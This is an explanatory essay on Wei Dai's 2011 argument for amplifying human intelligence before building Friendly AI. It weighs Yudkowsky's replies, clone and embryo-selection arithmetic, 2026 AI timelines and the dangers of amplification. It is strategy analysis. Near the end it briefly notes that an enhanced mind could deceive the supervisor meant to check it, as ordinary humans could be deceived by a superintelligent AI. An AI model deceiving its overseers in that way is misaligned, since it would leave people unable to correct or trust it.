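# Wei Dai's "Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies" (2011) and the case for amplifying human intelligence before building AI

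## What did the post argue, and what plan was it arguing against?

*Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* is a short essay that Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on cryptography and digital money, posted in 2011 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It compares two plans for people who expect minds far more intelligent than any human to appear and want that to go well. They could try to build such a mind as an AI straight away, or they could make humans smarter first and leave the AI to those smarter humans. Wei Dai leaned towards making humans smarter first, whereas the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, had chosen to try to build the AI straight away.

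In this literature, the Singularity is the arrival of intelligence far above the human level and the upheaval that would follow. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines smart enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and quickly surpass human intelligence. A Friendly AI (FAI) is a superintelligent AI built so that it reliably serves human values. Yudkowsky explains "Friendly" as "benevolent" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. An Unfriendly AI (UFAI) is a superintelligent AI whose goals conflict with human values, whether or not anyone intended that.

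Intelligence amplification (IA), which some writers call augmentation or enhancement, means raising human intelligence by biological, medical or technical means. One form is embryo selection, in which parents or doctors choose among IVF embryos according to genetic predictions of a trait. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed software copy of a particular person's brain. De novo AI is AI that programmers write from scratch. Neuromorphic AI falls between these two because it uses the brain's mechanisms without copying any particular person. The "AI first" strategy is to build Friendly AI directly, and the "IA first" strategy is to amplify or emulate human minds before trying to build Friendly AI.

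### The plan to build Friendly AI

According to Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Yudkowsky originally wanted AI built as fast as possible because he assumed it would have good goals by default. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that a private research team would design a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design. He then gave up the assumption about good goals, and the plan became to work out how to make such a system Friendly and build that. This kind of AI was later called a "sovereign", as opposed to a "task" AI, which does limited jobs, or an "oracle", which answers questions.

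People disagree about how literally the institute meant to build Friendly AI itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues described its aim more broadly in print, as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Under Wei Dai's 2025 post, a commenter who had spent about a decade around the institute's researchers remembered them trying to make technical progress, grow a public research field and improve the sanity of key decision-makers. Wei Dai replied that the old debate concerned an earlier period. Another participant, jessicata, found a passage according to which Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Wei Dai's reading looks right for 2011, apart from a slight difference in emphasis. The first commenter conceded that the plan might predate their contact with the institute. After rereading the old threads, they were more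 willing to believe that people had argued for simply building Friendly AI and against augmenting human intelligence.

Yudkowsky had considered enhancing human intelligence and decided not to pursue it, partly for practical reasons. On 9 December 2002 he wrote that he would gladly hand over his ideas if someone put up at least a hundred million dollars a year and found a way through the legal problems with the FDA, the American drug regulator. He wrote that nobody was giving the idea that sort of attention, and meanwhile Moore's Law, the steady growth of computing power, "goes on ticking". In 2008 a commenter called Dynamically_Linked brought up this passage under Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay about his discovery that the Friendly AI problem was much harder and more dangerous than he had thought. The commenter asked how far back in his decision tree Yudkowsky had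 gone after that discovery, and whether AI was still the best route.

### Where the alternative came from

In a note in the 2025 discussion, Wei Dai credits the idea of intelligence amplification (IA) to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer he read at college. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge named several ways to reach superhuman intelligence: superhumanly intelligent computers, networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He used "intelligence amplification" mainly for the networks and the interfaces. His suggested projects included human-computer teams at chess tournaments, better group software and the internet. He thought IA was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in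 humans.

Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, but he did not. One of his reviewers said that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". This worry bears directly on a claim Wei Dai made in 2011.

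Wei Dai began arguing with the institute in 2004. In the message he quotes from that year, he advised it to put more resources into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and to explore other approaches, for example by studying human cognition and planning how to do IA once the technology arrived. This is most of his 2011 position, without the specific technologies he names in the later post. He credits the term "iterated embryo selection", meaning selection over several generations in the laboratory, to a 2009 discussion by Carl Shulman, then a researcher associated with the institute.

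Shortly before the 2011 post Wei Dai had published a companion piece, little more than an outline, which lists the ways humanity or its values might survive the Singularity. He thought this list logically had to come before any question about where to push. It has three main branches:

- **Uploading first.** The uploads might make themselves superintelligent and take over the world, take it over as a coordinated "superorganism" and improve themselves at leisure, or compete with one another.
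- **IA first.** The outline offers cloning a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann (probably a government project), gradual genetic enhancement of children (probably through the market), drugs, and direct links between brains and computers.
- **Code first**, meaning de novo AI. Here the possibilities divide by the size of the project, from an international one down to a small organisation, by how secret it is, and by whether the good outcome comes from planned Friendliness or from luck of some kind.

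The "IA first" branch ends with the question of whether uploading or code comes next, so the outline treats amplification as a stage on the way to something else. A commenter objected that the branches are not real alternatives, since people and machines will improve together. Wei Dai replied that the order could be judged at the moment when pure machine intelligences exceed augmented humans in total intelligence, power and wealth. If augmented humans are well above ordinary humans by then, IA came first; if not, uploading or code did. He also added a fourth branch for simultaneous development. The test is useful because it shows how demanding "IA first" is, since amplified humans have to get far ahead of ordinary ones before machines overtake them.

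### Yudkowsky's case for AI first

Yudkowsky gave the fullest defence of the institute's choice in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He compared building AI to designing a 747, and enhancing human intelligence to inflating a bird to the size of one. The bird already flies, as the brain already thinks, but that doesn't mean enlarging the bird is easier than designing the plane.

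Yudkowsky then considered two cases. If AI is naturally far harder than enhancement, amplified humans will arrive first whatever Friendly AI researchers do, and the research does no harm. If AI is easier, waiting for amplified humans could be fatal, because someone else would build an AI before a Friendly one existed. He concluded that deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help only in "a relatively small region of possibility", and that in a large region it would be irrelevant or harmful. He also saw safety problems in enhancement, serious enough that he would have to ask whether Friendly AI should come first.

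He said that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was either easier or safer than augmentation, that he would be "pleasantly surprised" if augmented humans got there first, and that he might switch jobs if a technique was both safer and powerful enough. He also did not want AI in general to go faster. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* points out that the chapter explicitly recommends against accelerating de novo AI technology.

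Wei Dai quoted the chapter's conclusion under his own post and objected to the phrase "no harm done". He argued that if unfriendly AI is about as hard as intelligence amplification, and Friendly AI is much harder than either, then attempting Friendly AI does do harm, because it draws people and money away from intelligence amplification and in other ways makes unfriendly AI more likely to come first. That case falls within Yudkowsky's small region, so the disagreement is over how small the region is. The answer depends on how much further off Friendly AI is than unfriendly AI, and on how much a Friendly AI project helps everyone else who is building AI. Yudkowsky's case analysis treats that help as roughly zero, which seems to be its weakest point.

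### From the question to the inverted U

Wei Dai opens the post by asking "In what direction should we nudge the future" to have the best chance of a positive Singularity and get the most from it. "We" meant the institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, LessWrong and the surrounding community. Vinge had also wondered what "the right guiding nudge" might be. Wei Dai considered other wordings. He thought Yudkowsky instinctively asked what quest to embark on to save the world, and that talk of quests appeals to the part of the mind that shows off rather than the part that plans. He found "What strategy maximises expected utility?" too technical to guide anyone's intuition, and nobody had the tools to answer it formally. A later strategy series on the same site, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, opens with Wei Dai's question, crediting him and replacing "Singularity" with "intelligence explosion".

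The next assumption is that humanity will want at least one Friendly superintelligence sooner or later, whether someone writes it from scratch or makes it by improving human minds, because otherwise an unfriendly one will eventually arise or civilisation will collapse. Wei Dai thought a world with nothing smarter than ordinary humans was unlikely to stay stable over the billions of years left to the universe. One commenter objected that if the goal is to cure ageing, end scarcity and settle space, a group of amplified humans might manage without superintelligent AI for a long time. If anything, this objection strengthens the argument for IA first, because it makes the second step less urgent.

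The choice between the strategies then depends on two unknowns. The first is how hard it is to build a Friendly AI (FAI) from scratch. In Wei Dai's deliberately extreme example, if the job takes at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there is little point in pushing for AI first. The second is the risk that people trying to build FAI will build unfriendly AI (UFAI) by accident, or help others to build it. In the comments he explained how they might help others. Competitive people may take an FAI project as a challenge and start their own, and ideas and code leak. Campaigning to delay AI is also awkward while building one. He wondered whether would-be FAI researchers should keep to subjects that are of no use to anyone building UFAI, such as the theory of what moral claims mean, and avoid those useful for both kinds of AI, such as reasoning about uncertain mathematical facts.

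About the accident risk he made one structural claim, in a parenthesis: plotted against the intelligence of the builders, it forms an inverted U. He gave no derivation, but a simple one is available. The risk is the chance that a group builds a superintelligent AI at all, multiplied by the chance that what it builds is unfriendly. The first factor rises with the group's intelligence. If the second falls, the product is small at both ends and large in the middle. Here are three groups of builders, with numbers invented purely for illustration:

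| Builders | Chance of building a superintelligent AI | Share of those AIs that are Friendly | Outcome: FAI | Outcome: UFAI | Outcome: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest ability | 2% | none | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Brilliant by present standards | 60% | 1 in 10 | 6% | 54% | 40% |
| Strongly amplified | 80% | 19 in 20 | 76% | 4% | 20% |

The middle group is the dangerous one, and Wei Dai worried that the institute belonged to it. The post doesn't mention that the curve also poses a problem for his own side, because on its rising slope more intelligence means more danger. A programme that lifted builders from the first row to the second would multiply the accident risk by twenty-seven. A little amplification could therefore be worse than none, so the plan needs either a large jump in intelligence or some way to keep partly amplified people from trying to build AI.

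The argument also depends on the second factor falling. One commenter asked for evidence that researchers of von Neumann's calibre would do significantly better, and proposed that they should at least double the probability that a general AI, if they built one, would be Friendly. Wei Dai had no such evidence. He replied that if even they could not attempt FAI at acceptable risk, he would expect them to notice and look for a more indirect route, provided they were no less rational than present researchers. He told another commenter that smarter people would find the gap between FAI and UFAI narrower, and so be less tempted to skimp on safety, and that they would see the danger more clearly. These are reasons to expect the curve to fall eventually, but they do not show at what point it would.

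### Two thresholds

Wei Dai felt that ordinary humans had a low chance of building Friendly AI (FAI), even with unlimited money, and a high risk of producing or contributing to unfriendly AI (UFAI). Part of his intuition was that there must be some minimum intelligence below which the chance of building FAI is negligible. Humans seemed to him "at best just barely smart enough" to build a superintelligent UFAI, and he thought it would be surprising if FAI and UFAI required the same minimum intelligence.

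A Friendly AI is a superintelligent AI that meets an extra condition, so building one takes at least as much intelligence as building a superintelligent AI of any kind. If it takes more, a species just smart enough to build a superintelligent AI probably isn't smart enough to build a Friendly one. The inference is sound, but it depends largely on "just barely", since a species far above the lower threshold could well be above both.

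Several commenters criticized that phrase. One observed that humans seem just barely smart enough for many things, especially when those things are only just becoming possible. Anyone working at the frontier would have this impression, so it is poor evidence about how much ability humans have to spare. Another commenter thought humans were easily smart enough, given another five hundred years without a catastrophe. The last five hundred years had produced probability theory, the last hundred utility theory, and the last fifty a formal theory of causation, and this commenter saw no reason why the next five hundred should fall short.

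The commenter's deeper objection was that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, which is how the same species invented windmills and, much later, space shuttles. Wei Dai doubted that the example generalised. He argued that windmills take some mechanical intuition and trial and error, whereas shuttles need higher mathematics and computers, which people below a certain IQ cannot understand, let alone invent. A different humanity, he suggested, might have built windmills but never reached shuttles. The commenter thought that even a species whose members were all less intelligent would reach them eventually, if it developed institutions that produce science and avoided collapse for long enough, because people of lower ability can still learn science, though they take longer and each masters less.

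Wei Dai answered the five-hundred-year objection by saying that the argument assumes a horizon of at most a hundred years, and he extended that answer to this objection. If AI would take longer than that, he reasoned, uploading or IA would probably bring about the Singularity anyway, and building AI first would not be a realistic option. The commenter who had raised the five-hundred-year objection found the intuition much more plausible with that limit. Another commenter preferred 150 years, to allow for setbacks.

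Adding a time horizon saves the argument but changes it. A threshold now means the intelligence a group needs to finish within the time available, so it falls as the time lengthens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that today's researchers would need 60 years to build UFAI and 200 to build FAI, while amplified researchers would need 30 and 50. Given a century, today's researchers meet only the threshold for UFAI, while amplified researchers meet both. With five centuries, either group could build both, so minimum intelligence no longer matters and only the difference in development time is left. The commenter who brought up windmills conceded that FAI takes longer to develop than UFAI, all else equal.

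In the 2008 discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, told Yudkowsky that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI was a kind of AI problem with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable. That makes the search harder, so he was conceding the premise Wei Dai needed, that Friendly AI is harder to build than AI in general. Legg concluded that researchers should have a concrete AI design before trying to solve Friendliness, while Wei Dai wanted to amplify human intelligence first so that more capable people would do the work.

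### Smarter builders, and a delay

The first route in the post is to increase the number of geniuses, which Wei Dai defined as people at von Neumann's level, or with an IQ of 180 and above. He described cloning and embryo selection as known ways to do this. The community could invest in them directly or indirectly and, until they produced results "in the form of adult genius-level FAI researchers", try to reduce the other threats to human survival, for example by attempting to delay all significant AI efforts. A cloned or selected child would need decades to become a researcher. Another route was to use drugs, surgery and cognitive methods to raise the intelligence of people already alive. Or the community could push for brain emulation and then enhance the minds in software.

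The inverted U makes the delay essential, though it is easy to miss because it appears in parentheses. Without the delay, people in the middle row of the table would keep building AI while the better builders are still growing up.

Wei Dai gave two reasons for preferring these routes. First, they seemed to him more likely to succeed. Second, if an amplification effort ended in disaster, the future would more likely be "at least partly influenced by human values", because the resulting minds would have begun as human. A badly designed AI written from scratch might have nothing in common with its makers. Vinge's remark about fang and talon casts doubt on the second reason, since the human traits that survive in a badly amplified person might be harmful ones. The post does not address this.

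Wei Dai claimed very little certainty for any of this. He set aside "social/PR issues", though he conceded that they matter in the end. He guessed that every approach to the Singularity has similar issues, and that "raising the general sanity level" could partly ease them. The two deciding quantities involve what he called logical and philosophical uncertainty, which would have to be settled by more thought rather than more data, and he knew of no good formal tools for handling it. People could study the history of AI and philosophy, or practise correcting known biases, but he doubted this would reconcile such different intuitions. He presented his own view as a feeling and ended by asking readers for theirs.

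In the comments, Wei Dai added that Justin Shovelain had recently and independently circulated a draft arguing for IA first, and that most of the two dozen people who saw it agreed or nearly agreed. Wei Dai was a little surprised that so few people were arguing for AI first, and he came across Yudkowsky's chapter while looking for someone who had made that case.

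## Could smarter researchers have arrived before dangerous AI?

The obvious objection to Wei Dai's plan is that it is slow. A commenter on the 2011 post raised this objection on behalf of Yudkowsky and others who would probably disagree with Wei Dai. The commenter argued that if humans are already smart enough to build unfriendly AI, economic, political and psychological pressures will lead someone to build it within a few decades, and that raising smarter humans probably takes longer. The commenter also saw no reason why smarter humans would escape the same pressures.

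Wei Dai answered that building Friendly AI is probably too slow as well. Friendly AI is at least as hard to build as unfriendly AI, so anyone trying to build it first starts at a disadvantage. Making smarter humans could turn out to be much easier than building unfriendly AI, since the difficulties of the two are not logically connected. He concluded that smarter humans are more likely than Friendly AI to arrive in time.

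The comparison mostly works. Suppose UFAI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next sixty years, and FAI always takes ten years longer. Then FAI never comes first, but smarter researchers who take thirty years to produce have a 50% chance of arriving before UFAI. Those researchers still have to build an FAI, or stop everyone else from building a UFAI. If that takes another twenty years, their chance of being in time falls to one in six.

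A sixth is better than zero, but the argument gives no reason to think the real figure is that high, because two difficulties can be independent even if one is far greater than the other. Another commenter suspected that UFAI was much easier than amplification of the strength Wei Dai hoped for. Zero is also a little too low for the AI-first approach. FAI takes longer than UFAI for teams of equal skill and size, but a team well ahead of its rivals could use its lead to work on safety and still finish first. Wei Dai's reply assumes that the Singularity Institute would have no such lead, which was reasonable for a small non-profit in 2011.

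### The price of ten thousand von Neumanns

Wei Dai quantified the plan in a 2012 post, *Modest Superintelligences*. Some readers doubted that an AI could improve itself explosively, and he wanted to show that a good Singularity was possible even if they were right. A "modest superintelligence", or MSI, is an entity that is powerful enough to take control of the future and prevent catastrophes, but can be built without rapid self-improvement.

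He described three stages. MSI-1 is a large group of human clones with von Neumann's level of intelligence, brought up to work together on a single goal, such as building the next stage. MSI-2 is ten billion emulations of von Neumann, each running at ten times human speed, with institutions that take advantage of the workers being software. It would do a hundred billion years of von Neumann's work every calendar year. MSI-3 has 10²⁰ emulations running at a thousand times human speed.

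Wei Dai estimated that the first stage would cost $10 million per clone and about $100 billion in all, which he compared to the Apollo project. Copies of the post give the number of clones as 10⁵, but 100,000 clones at that price would cost $1 trillion. The $100 billion total would pay for 10,000. Wei Dai wrote of "10000 copies" in the comments, and his readers discussed groups of ten thousand, so he probably based his estimate on that number.

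He thought a nation that spent that much would have a reasonable chance of an insurmountable lead in whatever technologies drive the Singularity. The lead has to be large because, without an intelligence explosion, a narrow win in brain emulation would only start a competition between emulations. If there were one, the winners would still need time to finish their FAI research before a rival stumbled on a dangerous AI. One commenter doubted that the project would outrun progress as usual. Spending $10 million per clone doesn't help with this, since the clones would take just as long to grow up.

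### How good the clones would be

A clone of a genius would probably be less exceptional than the original, and several commenters calculated by how much. Suppose intelligence follows a normal distribution, half of its variation is inherited, and von Neumann was one in a billion, or about six standard deviations above the mean. His score is T = G + E, where G is the contribution of his genes, E is the contribution of everything else, and each has half the variance.

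Someone who scores +6 probably got lucky in both parts. Since the parts count equally, the best guess is +3 from each. A clone inherits the same G but gets a new E, which in the median case is zero. The median clone therefore scores +3, equivalent to an IQ of 145, which about one person in 750 reaches. The genes are rarer than the score, because G has a standard deviation of about 0.71. A G of +3 is therefore 4.24 of its own standard deviations above average, which about one person in 90,000 reaches.

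Some clones would do much better than the median, but with the correct standard deviation of 0.71 for E, only about one in 90,000 would surpass von Neumann. One commenter expected about a hundred out of 100,000, which assumes a standard deviation of 1. Nobody can know von Neumann's G exactly, though, and allowing for the chance that his genes were better than the best guess raises the corrected estimate to an average of about 27 in 100,000, or about three in a group of ten thousand.

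These results depend heavily on the assumption that half the variation is inherited. If four-fifths were inherited, which is near the top of what twin studies suggest for adults, the median clone would score 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, about one in 1.3 million. A commenter noted that the calculation assumes von Neumann's genes were drawn from a population with an average IQ of 100, and that a more able family would justify a higher estimate. Another warned that heritability figures can overstate the effect of genes because families also pass on culture.

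Wei Dai asked whether the best upbringing money could buy would make up the difference. It might make up some of it, but in twin studies, differences between children in the same home account for more of the variation than the home itself does. Those differences include chance events in brain development, which are much harder to change with money than the home is.

If one half is about right, the first stage looks less impressive than its name suggests. On the same normal curve, roughly eleven million people alive today are at or above the one-in-750 level. Ten thousand more would make a fine research staff, but governments could already recruit one of that quality. Any advantage the clones had over such recruits would have to come from their few outliers, or from how well near-identical people cooperate.

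### What embryo selection can deliver

Embryo selection, the other of Wei Dai's "known ways" to get more geniuses, requires a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, an essay by a geneticist, says the companies do little more than compute such a weighted sum. In 2011 nobody had a useful score for intelligence. A commenter on the 2012 post explained that researchers would first have to identify the relevant variants in large studies.

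The same commenter estimated that embryo selection might eventually raise a child's IQ by 8 to 12 points, if parents could choose one of six embryos from an IVF cycle and the ranking were nearly perfect. With imperfect genetic knowledge, the gain would be smaller.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that such estimates require only the amount of genetic variation between siblings and the accuracy of the score within families. The expected gain is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* embryos exceeds the average one, multiplied by the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings. With ten embryos, the best exceeds the average by about 1.54 standard deviations.

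Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known estimate in 2014. Assuming perfect prediction and a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos, they calculated that selecting the best of ten would gain 11.5 points, and the best of a thousand only 24. Much larger gains would require several generations of selection in the laboratory, using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues used the genetic scores then available and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points for the best of ten.

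Prediction has improved a good deal since then. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and on 736 pairs of American children. Sibling tests matter here because a score can pick up the advantages of well-off families along with the effects of genes, and, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out, the companies only compare genomes from one family.

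In the British sample, the score's correlation with test results fell only slightly, from 0.41 among unrelated people to 0.36 within families. The test had just 13 questions, and after correcting for its unreliability, the researchers estimated the within-family correlation with general ability at about 0.45 across the two samples. By the formula above, a correlation of that size implies a gain of a little over 7 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The researchers kept the score's construction secret because it underlies a commercial product, so outsiders can't check its accuracy, but the researchers did run the same tests on a weaker score built from public results. The new score also worked less well in people of non-European ancestry, and its effect among African Americans was about two-thirds as large.

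Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up that began selling embryo comparisons in June 2025, claims much the same. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company announced in September 2026 that the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos would differ by an expected 14.3 IQ points. The expected gain for parents who would otherwise have got an average embryo is half that, about 7.2 points, or about 5.4 with five embryos. The company says that its model explains about 19% of the variation in its family tests. The formula also gives 7.2 points at that accuracy, so the company's arithmetic is sound if its accuracy figure is correct.

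In the same month, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The finding is compatible with the company's average. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a score this accurate picks the brighter of two embryos slightly less than two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance.

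Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, describes scientists as divided over the companies' promises. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2026) holds that doctors should not use the scores to select nonmedical traits at all, and would allow other uses only in supervised research. Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for when a score is accurate enough to use on embryos. Nobody has yet tested the predicted IQ gains on children born after selection. Companies are still selling the predictions, and in December 2026 CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) described Nucleus as offering predictions of intelligence.

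Even if the companies are right, 7 points is very little for Wei Dai's purpose. On a normal curve, only about one person in 20 million reaches his genius level of IQ 180. Selection would make such people several times more common, but we would still expect fewer than one among 100,000 selected children born to parents of average ability. Choosing exceptional parents or having many more embryos would help far more. The 2012 commenter mentioned claims that scientists would be able to produce huge numbers of eggs within a decade, but warned that such predictions had a poor record. Fourteen years later, the supply of embryos still limits selection, as SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports.

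### Cloning, editing and emulation

Nobody knew how to produce people by cloning in 2011 either. The 2012 commenter said that nobody could clone humans. Even if the method that produced Dolly the sheep worked on people, each success would come with many miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children. Biologists have since derived human stem cells from cloned embryos and cloned a few monkeys, with many failures for each live birth, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Cloning von Neumann would be harder than cloning a living donor, because he died in 1957 and someone would have to recover his genome and rebuild it in a living cell.

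Editing could in principle go much further than selection, because it isn't limited to the variants that two parents carry. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018, but he had targeted a single gene, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of variants with small effects. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, told SynBioBeta that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

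TsviBT (2025) is more optimistic in *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a book-length survey of ways to make large changes to a child's genome. TsviBT thinks the bottleneck is giving a cell with the desired genome the right epigenetic state (the chemical marks that control which genes are active) so that it can develop into a healthy baby, rather than the scores or making the cell. Reproductive cloning has the same difficulty. TsviBT believes the work would take much less than a Manhattan Project, and the survey covers methods that seem feasible within about two decades.

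Whole brain emulation would avoid the wait for children to grow up, since a copy of an adult starts as an adult. But in 2026 nobody can emulate a human brain. The first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Work towards emulation might also help people build neuromorphic AI, which would bring dangerous AI sooner instead of producing smarter researchers first.

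### Two clocks

Every route that begins with an embryo has a delay that more money can't shorten. An embryo that parents select at the end of 2026 becomes a baby in 2027 and an 18-year-old in 2045, who would still need more training to do research. Even von Neumann was 22 when he got his doctorate, so 25 is an optimistic age for a first serious contribution. The last row of this table assumes that large-scale genome engineering arrives in 2036, about halfway through TsviBT's two decades.

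| Method | First embryos | Children turn 18 | Children turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method already working when Wei Dai posted | 2011 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Embryo selection as companies now sell it | 2026 | 2045 | 2052 |
| Large-scale genome engineering | 2036 | 2055 | 2062 |

The timeline for AI is much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast the AI Futures Project published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

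Their simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. This surprised the forecasters, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up of this size less than a 4% chance by November. Their forecast has moved so far in three months that it could move back again. That would hardly affect the comparison with embryo selection, because AI could arrive seventeen years later than they expect and still come before children selected as embryos today turn 18.

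An earlier start would not have been enough either. If cloning or strong selection had worked on the day Wei Dai posted, the oldest of the new geniuses would now be about 14. So the commenter's objection was right about any version of the plan that does not delay AI development. The plan would need a delay of about ten years beyond 2027 if the technology had been ready in 2011, and of about twenty-five years for children selected now, plus the time they then take to build an FAI.

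If governments could hold back AI until 2052, researchers of ordinary ability would also have those twenty-five years to work on FAI. Amplification would then be attractive only if they were unlikely to succeed even with the extra time, which is the threshold argument again, and no longer because it might win a race. Unamplified people would also have to negotiate and enforce the delay.

Drugs or surgery that worked on adults would shorten the delay, but nothing available in 2026 comes close to turning a good researcher into a von Neumann. The stimulants some healthy people take have small effects at best. A commenter on the 2012 post suggested freeing gifted people from office politics, grant applications and worries about college fees, and perhaps giving them somewhat better drugs for concentration.

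Wei Dai was open to a version without any biology. He believed that ten thousand copies of the most intelligent person would far outperform the ten thousand most intelligent people, but if he was wrong, he would be happy with an "MSI-0.9", which would gather ten thousand top people and set them to work. A government could start that next year. It would put more able people on the problem without making any of them smarter, so it would help only if the problem can be solved with existing levels of human intelligence.

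Computers have amplified researchers much faster than biology has. One commenter on the 2011 post expected that humans working with slightly less advanced machines would build the advanced ones, and that the humans' genes would hardly matter. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Safety researchers can use the same tools, but so can everyone building more powerful AI, which leaves less time for any slower kind of amplification.

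## What could go wrong with amplifying or copying human minds?

Wei Dai wrote little about the dangers of amplification in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, except that he expected human values to keep some influence on the future even after a disaster. This claim is hard to assess because he doesn't describe the disaster, and even a permanent dictatorship of amplified people would preserve some human values. The claim also applies only to disasters in which amplified or copied humans stay in charge. If they went on to build an Unfriendly AI (UFAI), its goals would determine the future instead.

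### Tampering with a working brain

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky worried that enhancement might damage a person's sanity. He argued that natural selection never had to make the brain easy to modify, and that the brain's parts have adapted to work together within narrow limits. A change in the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can be enough to bring on schizophrenia. So a surgeon who knew how to make someone smarter would still have to check whether that person stayed sane. Values are harder to check than sanity, because people whose desires had shifted might pass every psychiatric test and be content with the change.

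This worry is much greater for some routes than for others. A clone of von Neumann would carry a genome that has already produced one sane adult, and a couple who select an embryo get a child they could have had anyway. Large-scale genome engineering is riskier because it would assemble a combination of variants that no living person has. Drugs or surgery strong enough to turn an adult into a genius would be riskier still, and emulations are the riskiest, since whoever runs them can change anything in software.

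In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk Anna Salamon gave for MIRI, Salamon and Shulman warn that once people start editing emulations, "the brains can become inhuman fast". *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) is more hopeful. Eth grants that every modification risks changing an emulation's values, but expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into people they didn't want to be. The brain also tolerates small disturbances, and psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies in a human mind.

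Someone who wants to avoid a bad change may still fail to notice it. If each modification had a 1% chance of shifting someone's values undetected, the chance of at least one such shift in a hundred modifications would be 63%. Each version would also judge the next by its own standards, which might already have shifted. A project could keep the unedited original running to judge every successor, which seems a good safeguard for modest enhancements. But a strongly enhanced successor might be able to fool the original. Ordinary humans would have the same problem supervising a superintelligent AI.

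### Whose side would they be on?

One commenter on Wei Dai's post objected that motivating very smart people to reduce AI risk "is itself an alignment problem". Such people might speed AI up instead, or do nothing. Wei Dai expected smarter people to see the danger more clearly, which is plausible, but people who see a danger don't always avoid it. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind two years after his exchange with Yudkowsky about how much longer Friendliness would take. Von Neumann, who understood nuclear weapons about as well as anyone alive, worked on the atomic bomb and afterwards favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union.

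In Wei Dai's 2012 plan, *Modest Superintelligences*, the clones are "indoctrinated from birth" to work together towards a goal. One reader thought that doing this very reliably was more fantastical than the intelligence enhancement, and another warned about rebellious young men. Someone replied that it might not have to be very reliable, and that giving the clones Yudkowsky's essays on rationality at a young age might work well enough. Another proposal was to raise more children than the project needed, keep the single-minded ones and let the others do something else. But those others would grow up to have von Neumann's ability and no attachment to the project, and they could work for anyone building AI.

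If the indoctrination did work, it would be open to a different objection, which one commenter raised by saying the scheme sounded totalitarian. Wei Dai replied that the commenter was "in for a surprise" on learning what controls he had in mind for the emulations of the second stage. He was referring to Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which argues that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. The talk by Salamon and Shulman describes one way to control emulations, in which an operator saves a copy of a worker at a moment of peak productivity and restarts from it whenever the worker begins to feel differently. A dictator could use the same technique to keep everyone's goals from changing. A group controlled in this way is safe only if whoever controls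 it has good aims, and Wei Dai expected a national government to pay for the first stage.

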